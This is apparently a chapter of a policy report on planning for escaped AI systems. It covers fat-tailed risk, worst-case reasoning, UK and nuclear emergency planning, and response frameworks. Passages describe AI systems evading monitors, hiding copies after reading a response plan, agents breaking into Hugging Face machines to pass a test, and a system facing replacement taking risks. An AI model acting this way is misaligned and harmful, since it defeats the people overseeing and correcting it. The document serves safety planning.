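### Thin data make extreme outcomes more likely

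In a graph of how likely each outcome is, the "tails" are the extreme outcomes at either end. A tail is fat if probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that people with little data about a danger should expect its tail to be fat.

A standard statistical example shows why. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a known average and a known standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. Now suppose the spread is unknown and has to be estimated from four observations, which may happen to lie close together and make it look too small. Once this possibility is included, the chance of a value more than five estimated standard deviations above the average is about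 one in 270. An extreme value is now about 13,000 times more likely from the planner's point of view, although the danger itself has not changed.

Weitzman, an economist writing about global warming, combined 22 studies of how far temperatures would eventually rise if carbon dioxide doubled. After allowing for gases that thawing soils might release, he estimated a 5% chance of a rise of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain", but his argument did not depend on their precise values. We have no past experience of warming this large, so we cannot use experience to rule it out.

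Weitzman proved what became known as the dismal theorem. With a fat tail and a common way of measuring welfare, the expected benefit of having slightly more to consume in the future becomes infinite, because people would need it so desperately in the worst cases. Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything now to have slightly more in reserve. He avoided the infinity by limiting how bad the loss of civilisation could be, but the best policy then depends heavily on that limit.

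#### Nordhaus's criticism

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and do not apply to many kinds of uncertainty. A simplified version in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) makes the conditions easier to see. Let c be consumption, and let

utility = c^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

where α is greater than 1 and measures how strongly people dislike risk. Utility falls without limit as c approaches zero. Suppose that the likelihood of very low consumption is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Multiplying likelihood by utility gives a quantity proportional to −c^(k + 1 − α), and its total over all low values of c is finite only if

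α < k + 2.

Expected utility is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, so ordinary calculations work, but it is minus infinity when α = 3.5 and k = 1. A fat tail therefore produces the dismal result only if it is very fat or people dislike risk very strongly.

Nordhaus also thinks that no sensible society could treat the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad, because it would then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact was one in 10^1,000,000. In two sets of historical data on economic collapses, the tail was not fat enough to produce the theorem's result. That evidence is useful for ordinary disasters, but historical data cannot include a collapse that left no survivors.

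His most important point for emergency planners is that the theorem does not include policies. If asteroid impacts had an extremely fat tail but nobody could prevent the worst ones, those impacts should not affect how much people spend on defence. Similarly, the possibility of an escaped AI system that no preparation could slow down gives planners no reason to prepare more.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that his basic ideas did not depend on the particular mathematics. Many formulas fitted equally well with what economists knew about the damage from small temperature rises, but they gave enormously different estimates of the damage at high temperatures. Economists had chosen the one they used mostly because it was familiar.

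Estimates of damage from AI escapes have the same weakness. If a system running at one outside site causes 1 unit of damage and a system running at two sites causes 4, the formulas n² and 4^(n − 1), where n is the number of sites, both fit perfectly. At ten sites, the first predicts 100 units and the second 262,144.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite version of the theorem implies conclusions that are too strong. But he accepts that tail events can be extremely important even when the calculation gives a finite answer, and planners need only this weaker claim. In the three-plan example, plan A's loss of 100 when barriers failed could be an average of 99 failures with losses of 50 and one with a loss of 5,050. A planner who dismissed the rare case as too unlikely to matter would overlook about half of that average.

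### Opponents look for the weakest point

The probability of an accident depends on how common the dangerous conditions are, unless somebody is looking for them. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris imagines ten clever people who check an AI system's proposed actions for hidden dangers. If the system wants to cause harm and is capable enough, it will propose something that all ten miss.

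Suppose a barrier has 10,000 points and ten of them are weak. An accident that strikes a random point has a 0.1% chance of hitting a weak one, and a tester who tries 1,000 random points has a 37% chance of finding no weakness. If the developer then repairs nine of the ten, the danger from accidents falls by 90%, but an opponent who can examine every point will still find the remaining one and get through. Good average test results are therefore poor evidence of how a barrier will perform against a capable opponent.

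The argument fails if nothing is selecting the harmful option, and Shlegeris admits to having wrongly applied it to training. Training might produce a dangerous model, but it is not aimed at producing one, so the important question is how common dangerous models are among those it could produce. If half of them were safe, humanity would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Once a dangerous model exists and is acting against people, the average no longer matters in the same way.

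Evidence can partly settle whether real systems act as opponents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched hard for ways around obstacles, but they did so to pass a test. That behaviour makes worst-case assumptions about barriers reasonable, because a system trying hard to finish a task will look for weak points as an opponent would. It gives much weaker support to worst-case assumptions about damage, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers to find an answer has no reason to do as much harm as it can there.

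An opponent's abilities matter too, because even a hostile system cannot use a weakness it cannot find. One researcher who commented on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* expected most worst-case assumptions to make safety problems impossible to solve. Emergency planners face the same difficulty, because every plan is equally useless if they assume that an escaped system can foresee and defeat every response. They therefore have to assume some limit on what the system can do.

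#### Other reasons for pessimistic assumptions

Shlegeris lists several reasons for worst-case thinking that apply even without an opponent. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is rarely true, because a method that works under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. A government could similarly assume that it cannot trust email during an AI escape, because staff who can coordinate by radio can also coordinate when email is safe.

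A system with many parts can also fail in many individually unlikely ways. With 100 independent faults that each have a 0.5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 39%. Somebody who dismissed each fault as too improbable would therefore underestimate the risk to the system as a whole.

People may also concentrate on bad scenarios because their work would make more difference there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as researchers make progress. On the standard version of that curve, a small amount of progress has an effect proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. The effect is about 25 times greater when p is 50% than when it is 1% or 99%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore pay attention to worse scenarios, even if they think those scenarios are unlikely. By the same reasoning, someone who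 expects disaster should pay attention to better ones.

### Preparing before there is a clear warning

Weitzman asked whether people can learn about a climate danger quickly enough to change course before it is too late. The same question applies to AI. If preparing for an emergency takes longer than the time between a clear warning and the emergency itself, people who wait for the warning will not be ready. For example, a parliament might need 18 months to pass a law on emergency shutdowns. If the first unmistakable warning came three months before a major escape, the parliament would have to start work at least 15 months before the warning to pass the law in time.

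An AI escape could come with much less warning than that. In July 2026, agents took control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines within 13 hours of getting in. Warnings also help only once someone understands them, and OpenAI's staff had misjudged earlier ones.

People who plan early know less about the threat. A government that wrote a detailed response plan in 2024 would probably have imagined a single system copying its weights, and might not have considered a thousand agents working together through a message board. An obsolete plan wastes money, and may also do harm if officials follow it because they have no other.

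If a plan might become obsolete, the chance of an escape must be higher to justify making it. Suppose that preparing uses 1 unit of resources and would save 40 units if an escape occurred. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is higher than 2.5%. If there is a 50% chance that the plan will be useless by the time people need it, the threshold doubles to 5%. That is a significant change, but it does not make early planning pointless.

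Some parts of a plan go out of date faster than others. Software that recognises one model's behaviour may be useless a year later. Other preparations will stay useful for much longer and also take longer to arrange, such as the legal authority to close a data centre, a hospital's ability to work from paper records, and an agreement between two governments to share information. It makes sense to start with these and leave the details that depend on a particular AI system until later.

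### Critics of worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) mainly criticized the response to terrorism, but his four objections apply to many other dangers. He argued that worst-case thinkers consider only one side of the cost-benefit analysis and expect other people to prove that a disaster is impossible. Their reasoning can support either side of almost any dispute, and it relies on what they can imagine instead of what they know.

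An AI escape illustrates the complaint that worst-case reasoning can support either side. If a government leaves its data centres connected, an escaped system might spread around the world, but if it disconnects them, hospitals might lose their records and patients might die. Anyone who considers only one of these outcomes can make the choice that risks it seem reckless.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a danger frightens people, they tend to think about how bad it would be and neglect how likely it is. He also argues that they forget that precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbade every serious risk would forbid the precautions too. For example, a national switch for disconnecting data centres could fail at the wrong moment, and a hostile government or a criminal might learn to use it.

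Planners can meet both criticisms by including the precaution's own dangers in the calculation. Suppose the switch has a 0.1% chance each year of preventing a loss of 100 units, an expected benefit of 0.1 units a year. If it also has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a loss of 10 units by accident or misuse, the expected harm is 0.05 units a year, and the switch is worth having as long as it is cheap to maintain. If the chance of accident or misuse is 2%, the expected harm is 0.2 units and the country is safer without it. Planners still need to make this comparison even if they accept the arguments about flawed estimates, fat tails and clever opponents, because an off-switch is also a complicated system with weak points, and estimates of its safety may be wrong too.

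Schneier's objection about imagination is harder to answer. When there is little data, outcomes that nobody has observed do get more weight, and a person with strong fears could use that to justify almost anything. The best protection is to make people state a mechanism and a probability. For example, someone who thinks a safety study may be flawed should be able to describe how a catastrophe would happen if it were, and roughly how likely that is.

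#### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Any method that multiplies probabilities by losses can run into a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to cause some vast harm if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always describe a harm large enough to offset the low probability, so the method seems to require you to hand over the wallet. If existential risk works the same way, a planner would have to obey whoever described the worst catastrophe.

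*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this has little to do with AI, because the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The paper compares the situation with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, after managers dismissed engineers' warnings. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, only a rough judgement based on experience. The managers still had to decide, since doing nothing was also a choice.

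This reply works for the danger as a whole but not for every project meant to reduce it. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10%, one research grant might reduce it by only one part in a trillion. Counting the 8 billion people alive today, that would save less than a hundredth of a life on average. Such a grant could look better than ordinary charity only if we also counted enormous numbers of future people, which brings back the mugging problem. Planners should therefore ask how much each measure would change the risk, and be suspicious when the whole case depends on multiplying a tiny change by a vast number of future people.

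#### Clarke's defence of thinking about what is possible

The sociologist Lee Clarke is more favourable to worst-case thinking. He argues that people should consider what is possible as well as what is probable, since a low probability can become an excuse for ignoring the consequences. His book *Worst Cases* includes an imaginary disaster in which part of the continental shelf breaks off and sends a 75-foot wave into the American east coast. Academics had dismissed the scientists who warned about it because the chance was "vanishingly small".

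The story is weak as an argument because an author can make any warning come true, and readers don't learn how many similar warnings would have been false alarms. Clarke's other examples are more useful to planners. In one, health officials in an imaginary flu epidemic vaccinate the very young and the very old because they have made wrong assumptions about the disease. Real officials could check their own plans for a similar error without knowing how likely the epidemic is.

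Clarke and Schneier disagree less than they seem to, because thinking about a possibility is different from acting as if it were certain. A government can spend an afternoon working out what it would do if escaped AI systems were running in twenty countries, and it might discover that nobody has the authority to contact the other governments. Building a second national communications network is far more expensive, and Schneier is right that the government should first consider how likely the scenario is and how else it could use the money.

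### Preparing for escape without longtermism

Longtermism is roughly the view that the best things people can do now are mostly those that benefit the far future. Many people reject it. They may doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead, or think that people alive now have a stronger claim to help than people who may never exist.

Most of the case for giving extra weight to the worst outcomes does not depend on longtermism. A safety study can be wrong whether or not future generations matter, and thin data, capable opponents and short warnings cause the same problems for a government that cares only about its present citizens. *Probing the Improbable* counts only the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, not future generations, in its main calculation about the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance that the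 safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case, would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

The same calculation applies to the invented study of AI escape. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means eight expected deaths among 8 billion people. Correcting for a possible flaw raised the probability to one in ten thousand, which means 800,000 expected deaths. A government could justify a substantial effort to prevent those deaths without counting anyone born after today.

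The argument from irreversibility would be much weaker. Extinction would still kill everybody and leave nobody to learn from the mistake, but it would no longer be many times worse than a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity. Maxipok would lose its main justification. Planners would have less reason to favour measures that only help a small group of survivors rebuild civilisation, and more reason to protect hospitals, food and water for the people who depend on them now. They would also have to compare an AI escape with pandemics and wars by the number of people each is likely to harm, and put more money into whichever danger they could reduce most cheaply.

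## Which worst case to plan for

A government preparing for a severe AI escape has to decide how severe a case to plan for. Its planners might start with copies of one system running in four countries. Someone could then suggest forty countries, or add that the system has taken over part of the power grid or foreseen every countermeasure. Planners can always make a worst case worse by adding another detail, but if they kept doing so they would end up with a case in which no plan works, so they need a rule for where to stop.

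Britain's national emergency planners have a rule for choosing which worst case to plan for, and American nuclear regulators have developed others. A pandemic and two reactor accidents have since exposed weaknesses in both approaches.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

The UK government prepares for each major risk by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes this as a subjective judgement that falls between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, a scenario had to meet a likelihood threshold and represent the risk's consequences well enough to be informative. The British rule therefore excludes scenarios that officials consider implausible.

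A single department is responsible for each risk and writes its scenario with help from experts, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. Independent specialists review the result. Officials then score the scenario's likelihood over the next two years and its impact, each from 1 to 5, with each extra point meaning a tenfold increase. The 2019 edition of the government's classified register covered about 130 risks in this way.

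The House of Lords committee doubted that these scores could guide priorities. Estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which is at least one point on the scale. AI escape would be even harder to place, since expert guesses from 0.1% to 60% would differ by a factor of 600, or nearly three points. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, told the committee that the impact score was not meaningful either, because it averages different kinds of harm. A disaster that scored 5 for harm to people and 1 for each of six other kinds of harm would average less than 1.6.

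The two-year horizon was another weakness. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the committee that it gives "the wrong answer", and other witnesses said it misses dangers that build up slowly. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute were more concerned about "velocity", or how quickly an unlikely event can become likely. Velocity is probably the bigger problem for AI. METR expected its spring 2026 finding about rogue deployments to be outdated within months, while the British government updates its register every two years.

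### A severe scenario of the wrong kind

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. The 2019 flu scenario assumed that half the population would fall ill and 820,000 people would die. The scenario for other new infectious diseases assumed only 200 deaths, because the health department had based it on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that spread much less easily than flu.

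By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19. That was about a fifth of the deaths in the flu scenario and more than 800 times those in the other scenario. Officials had imagined a far deadlier disease but were still not ready for Covid-19. Heather Hallett, who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

British officials assumed that a plan for the most severe flu would also cover everything milder, and they were wrong. An AI plan could fail in the same way. A government that prepares for one system copying its weights to thousands of machines might become good at finding and deleting copies. That would not help it much with malicious instructions passing between ordinary AI assistants, even if the damage were smaller.

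The two disease scenarios also left out the case where preparation might have helped most, a pandemic that a very large testing and tracing system might slow. In the flu scenario, officials ignored any measures to stop the disease spreading because they found the effects hard to predict. In the scenario for other diseases, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring an outbreak under control. As a result, they did not adequately consider what staff, technology and laboratories a very large system would need.

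Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that assuming the harm could not be reduced was a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, accepted that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. Both points apply to AI. A plan that starts with escaped systems already running in twenty countries is useful, but planners who write only that plan may never ask what could have stopped the spread when it had reached only two countries.

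Some officials had rehearsed a similar emergency before the pandemic, so the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's criticisms do not rest on hindsight alone. Exercise Alice simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2016 and found that people needed clearer instructions on quarantine and protective equipment. The risk assessments also stated repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, the government did not produce one, and the Inquiry was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

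The numbers ministers received could also mislead them. A 2018 briefing for Hancock gave a 3% chance of a flu pandemic in any year and 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. The 3% was the chance of any flu pandemic, based on the three in the twentieth century, but the death toll was for an especially severe one. An AI briefing would make the same mistake if it paired the chance of any sandbox escape with the damage from an escape that spread worldwide.

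The scenarios also omitted the damage a response can do. The British economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and officials had not assessed that risk in advance.

#### How many scenarios are enough

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, had told the inquiry that her staff did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. She thought it more reasonable to build capabilities that people could adapt as events unfolded.

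Hammond's objection is serious, because each new scenario takes time from the others. But just one more pandemic scenario, for a new coronavirus that spread as widely as flu, would probably have led officials to consider mass testing and find the gap. A new scenario is most valuable when it requires something that the existing ones don't, so a deadlier version of the flu scenario would have added much less.

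Planners can also save effort by starting from consequences. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the House of Lords committee that very different disasters often have similar knock-on effects. A hospital that has lost its internet connection needs paper records whether the cause was a solar storm, a criminal or an escaped AI system. The government already combines the common consequences of its scenarios into general planning assumptions. This works well for keeping services running, but it doesn't help planners stop an escaped AI system, which, unlike a solar storm, may not stop on its own.

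In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report. The 2022 risk register included more general pandemic scenarios, which the Inquiry welcomed but called a work in progress.

### Nuclear accidents beyond the design basis

Nuclear engineers must choose a worst case before they build, because a wall needs a definite thickness. A design-basis accident is one that a plant must withstand without endangering the public. A standard example is a sudden break in the largest pipe of the reactor's cooling system. Engineers design the emergency pumps to cope with such a break, and the containment building around the reactor to withstand the steam it would release. An accident beyond the design basis is more severe, often because several safety systems fail together. Engineers knew that such accidents were possible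 but considered them too unlikely to design for fully.

This is a sensible way to decide what to build, but people living near the plant may still need a plan for something worse. Donna Hastie testified to the US Senate that American regulators had once required off-site emergency planning only within about three miles of a plant seeking a licence.

In 1976 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formed a task force to reconsider this. Its 1978 report, *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (NUREG-0396), proposed two zones around each large reactor. Within about 10 miles, officials would prepare to shelter or evacuate people from a radioactive cloud. Within about 50 miles, they would prepare to keep contaminated food, milk and water from reaching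 the public.

The task force considered a range of accidents rather than a single worst one, from design-basis accidents to meltdowns in which the containment building fails, and took account of how probable they were. In most meltdowns, people more than 10 miles away would not receive doses high enough to require shelter or evacuation. In the worst ones they might, but immediately life-threatening doses would be unlikely at that distance. The task force also expected that officials who had prepared thoroughly within 10 miles could extend the response further if necessary.

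American power reactors already had containment buildings when the task force proposed these zones, but it wanted plans for the surrounding area because nobody could rule out an accident that the building would not contain. When NRC staff later reviewed a new generation of reactor designs, they concluded that emergency planning should still be based on the possible consequences of a range of accidents (NRC, 1997). By the same reasoning, an AI developer that improves its sandbox should still plan for an escape.

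#### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, three months after the task force reported, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, but the authorities spent days unsure whether to evacuate the area.

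The NRC then proposed making the emergency zones part of its regulations and refusing operating licenses to new plants without approved plans for the surrounding area. Congress's auditors had already recommended the licensing condition, in a report written before the accident but dated two days after it. The accident therefore made regulators turn existing advice about planning beyond the plant's boundary into a legal requirement.

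The Fukushima accident exposed a different weakness when several safety systems that looked independent failed for the same reason. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Japanese plant, whose defences were designed for about 6 metres. The water knocked out most of the plant's backup power, and three reactors melted down. American regulators responded by requiring plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool a reactor after an accident worse than the plant was designed to withstand. This equipment is useful whatever cuts the power, so operators do not have to predict the cause.

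The accident also revived the argument over how far from a plant evacuation plans should extend. The American government advised its citizens in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from the plant, although evacuation plans at home covered only 10. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Disasters* (2011), a fact sheet from a campaign group, reported that about 250,000 people lived within 10 miles of one plant near New York City and 17 million lived within 50. A 50-mile plan would have had to cover nearly 70 times as many people, and traffic from the outer area might have trapped those closest to the reactor.

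American regulators kept the smaller evacuation zone. The federal regulations still refer to the 1978 report for the size of the zones, according to a copy last checked in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. No American accident since 1978 has required a full evacuation of a 10-mile zone, so the distance remains largely untested. The zones are better evidence that a society can plan for the failure of a barrier it trusts than that 10 miles is the right distance.

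### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

For AI, Gruetzemacher distinguishes worst cases by whether people could recover. If regaining control would be possible but extremely difficult, people need plans for halting the system, removing it and repairing the damage. A response plan is no use if regaining control would be impossible, so only work done beforehand can help.

That earlier work means finding out what would make recovery impossible and changing it. For example, an escaped system might control power stations that nobody could switch off by hand. If engineers had fitted manual controls years before, people could stop it, though the damage would be terrible. Gruetzemacher expects the most progress from studying cases near this boundary, where a change made in advance could make recovery possible, though with extreme losses.

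The approach assumes that even a superintelligent system cannot get around certain physical and mathematical limits. That is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that enough of these limits exist to keep recovery possible in every important case. Gruetzemacher calls for an exhaustive list of the conditions that recovery depends on, and admits that it is unclear which organisation could manage such a large project.

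#### What a futile response does to the three-plan example

The earlier example of three budgets shows why this boundary matters. Moving from plan A, all containment, to plan B, the split, cost 4 units if strong barriers sufficed and saved 40 if they failed, so plan B was better once q, the probability of failure, was above about 9%. If the saving is S instead of 40, plan B has the lower expected loss when

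q × S > (1 − q) × 4,

which is the same as

q > 4 / (4 + S).

If the response barely helps, so that plan B loses 98 instead of 60, the saving falls to 2 and the break-even probability rises to about 67%.

| Plan B's loss if barriers fail | Saving compared with plan A | Plan B is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 9% |
| 80 | 20 | 17% |
| 96 | 4 | 50% |
| 98 | 2 | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | Never |

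The catastrophe is equally bad for plan A in every row. Only the usefulness of the response changes, and that is enough to turn a strong case for preparing into a weak one. To justify a response budget, a planner therefore has to show how much the response would help, as well as how bad an escape would be.

This change affects decision rules differently. Suppose plan C, which puts everything into the response, now loses 97 if barriers fail. Maximin still selects plan C because the other plans lose 98 and 100, even though plan C does 18 units worse than plan A if strong barriers suffice. Minimax regret switches from plan B to plan A, whose largest regret is now only 3. Maximin is therefore a particularly poor guide when the worst case is nearly hopeless, because it can favor spending the whole budget on a response that makes almost no difference.

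Planners will not know in advance whether a failure would be hopeless, so they have to use the average saving across all failures. If the response would save 40 units in one failure out of ten and nothing in the rest, the average is 4 and q must be above 50%. The hopeless cases lower the overall value of a response, but they don't affect which response would work best in the other cases.

### The worst case in which planning changes the outcome

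It is best to plan for scenarios up to the worst one in which planning changes the outcome. Worse scenarios give the response team nothing more to do. Stopping much earlier could leave the team without preparations that would have saved lives.

If British officials had followed this rule, they would have needed to consider a pandemic that mass testing could slow. The American evacuation zones follow it fairly closely, because they cover the area where quick evacuation could prevent the most serious harm even in a severe meltdown. For AI escape, the worst case to plan for under this rule is probably a system that has spread to many sites in several countries while people still control their power supplies, communications and governments. A response would be extremely difficult but could still succeed.

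A team should not plan for this case alone, since British planners went wrong by relying on a single scenario. It also needs milder cases, such as a rogue deployment hidden inside a company, that require different skills.

#### Defining the hard cases away

One objection is that planners could use this rule to avoid their hardest problems. A government that doesn't want to pay for manual controls at power stations could declare that nothing would help once an AI system had taken them over. An AI company could say the same about the theft of its model's weights. Britain's flu scenario shows how easily this can happen without dishonesty. Officials took widespread illness as given, and they kept that assumption for years although the chief scientific adviser repeatedly urged them to think more about prevention.

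The objection is right that whether a case is "impossible" depends partly on what people have prepared. A case might be hopeless for a government with no emergency communications but manageable for one that bought radios five years earlier. Planners should therefore ask whether the existing response team could cope, and also whether any affordable work could change the outcome, even if it would take years.

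Planners can make the rule harder to abuse by publishing the mildest case that their plan cannot handle, or by giving it to an auditor. They should explain what makes recovery impossible in that case and what it would cost to change this. An outsider could then challenge a specific claim, such as the claim that no power station can have a manual switch. The auditor would need real authority. The House of Lords committee found that the British emergency planning unit had no power to formally audit other departments' preparations, which may help explain how a missing SARS plan went unnoticed for so long.

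Planners can also make the opposite mistake and treat a hopeless case as manageable because admitting otherwise would be embarrassing. If no affordable preparation would allow recovery, they should say so plainly and remove the case from the response plan, but keep it in the risk assessment. Admitting that recovery isn't possible gives developers and governments a stronger reason to prevent the case or to avoid building the system that could cause it.

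### Where the comparisons break down

Radiation doses usually fall with distance, so nuclear planners can draw a circle on a map. AI planners have no equivalent of a 10-mile radius, because software can cross the world without weakening. The number of sites a system occupies, or how long it has run undetected, may be a better measure of how far an escape has gone. AI planners also have nothing comparable to the detailed studies of reactor failures that nuclear planners could use, or to the records of earlier pandemics that health officials had.

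Unlike a reactor or a virus, an AI system could also study an emergency plan and change its behaviour in advance. It could read a published plan, or find a secret one on a computer it had broken into. If the plan depended on noticing a copy at a second site, a hostile system would have a reason to hide that copy first. A scenario that planners had considered unlikely could become the most likely one because they had prepared for the others.

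Keeping the plan secret would help only until the system found it, and secrecy also does harm. The House of Lords committee found that the British government's habit of secrecy had left local emergency workers and businesses without information they needed. It is safer to use measures that still work when an opponent knows about them, such as a manual switch at a power station, which a hostile system can't reach over a network.

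Gruetzemacher adds that visible preparations could deter a system from trying to take control, because it would be less confident of success. This would work only on systems that weigh their chances. Gruetzemacher also suggests that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. The agents that attacked Hugging Face give little support to either idea, since they were only trying to pass a test.

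The nuclear and pandemic comparisons are more useful for accidental loss of control, in which no system is working against the people trying to stop it. Hostile systems are closer to terrorists or foreign spies, who also study defences and look for gaps. The British register already includes malicious threats of this kind. Teams rehearsing for a hostile AI escape could give a copy of the plan to the people who play the AI system, so that they can look for gaps in it.

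## What plans for an escaped AI contain, and when they should be activated

Once planners have decided which escapes to prepare for, they need a set of actions and a rule for when to start them. Since 2025, researchers have published several outlines of possible actions, and RAND has put officials and analysts through a simulated crisis. The rule for when to start has received much less attention, but it is at least as important. Even a good plan is useless if officials wait too long for proof, and starting a drastic plan by mistake is dangerous.

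### Detection, escalation and halting the system

The RAND report by Somani and colleagues covers three parts of an emergency response: detecting that people are losing control of an AI, alerting people who can act, and halting the system. They found gaps in all three.

Developers look for danger mainly by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, and outside evaluators do limited checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can change it and run it with little oversight. Experts disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control, and therefore about the best warning signs.

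The most awkward gap for planners is the lack of a clear threshold for an emergency response. Companies' safety policies took different approaches to raising an alarm. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants named pre-agreed escalation thresholds among their priorities.

Somani and colleagues consider that ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential for halting a system but may not be enough. They recommend that developers prepare fast and flexible measures, and that governments track computing resources. A government with such records would at least know where a large model could run.

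OpenAI has since closed part of this gap on its own computers with a 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, but the rule does not cover when a government should step in.

China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a subject for emergency planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee has also issued guidance that sorts incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose measures for each of the four phases in the Chinese system:

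- Before an emergency, developers and authorities set up dedicated channels for reporting incidents, and companies share information about threats.
- To get early warning, authorities and the companies that rent out computing power watch for signs that an AI system is copying itself.
- During an emergency, the developer suspends public and internal access to the model, and computing providers cut off the hardware it needs to spread.
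- Afterwards, investigators look for what went wrong without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents and near misses.

Suspending internal access is a valuable addition, because a rogue deployment could run inside the developer's own company. As a precedent for withdrawing a model, Zhang and colleagues cite Google's February 2024 pause on Gemini generating images of people. This is less convincing, because switching off a feature is much easier than halting a system that resists.

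Zhang and colleagues also say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Their main proposal is for developers to commit in advance to strengthening safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve the problem alone.

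### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher gives the fullest account of what to do once an escape is under way. Gruetzemacher's framework sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt, and it includes different measures for hostile systems and for accidents.

| Class | Against a hostile system | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: disrupts one facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI systems against it | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, compulsory human approval |
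| 1: restricts important infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying the system computing power, international action | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing the national network, emergency control of computing power |
| 2: shuts infrastructure down widely | Stopping power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting links across borders |

The measures for accidents work like circuit breakers. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect when their frequency drifts, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. All of these happen automatically, and people can reset the systems once they have found the fault. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to disconnect the system if the breaker itself stops working properly, so that sabotaging the breaker would not keep the system connected.

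Against a hostile system, people decide on each step of the response, and more severe steps need approval from more senior officials. Gruetzemacher takes this structure from the "escalation ladders" of nuclear strategy, but uses it to keep the response proportionate rather than to signal to the opponent.

Gruetzemacher says that circuit breakers would be politically easy to install now, while authority for the most severe steps would need the kind of legal framework that governments reserve for national security. The comparison with stock exchanges suggests that AI circuit breakers would be easy to adopt but harder to design, because exchanges can use long records of price falls to choose a trigger. Nobody has comparable records of AI agents starting to coordinate, so the first AI circuit breakers will probably trip too often or too late.

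Class 1 measures work only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, so they would do little against a swarm on personal devices. Class 2 measures would stop more, but they could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore use them only with extremely high confidence that the threat is real and approval from the highest political level, but concedes that such confidence is unlikely to come quickly.

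The incident whose response requires the most certainty may also allow the least time to decide, which is a serious problem. Gruetzemacher suggests that operators might need standing instructions to shut down if they lose contact with the people in charge. Such instructions could be disastrous if an ordinary telephone failure triggered them.

### Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and specialised AI

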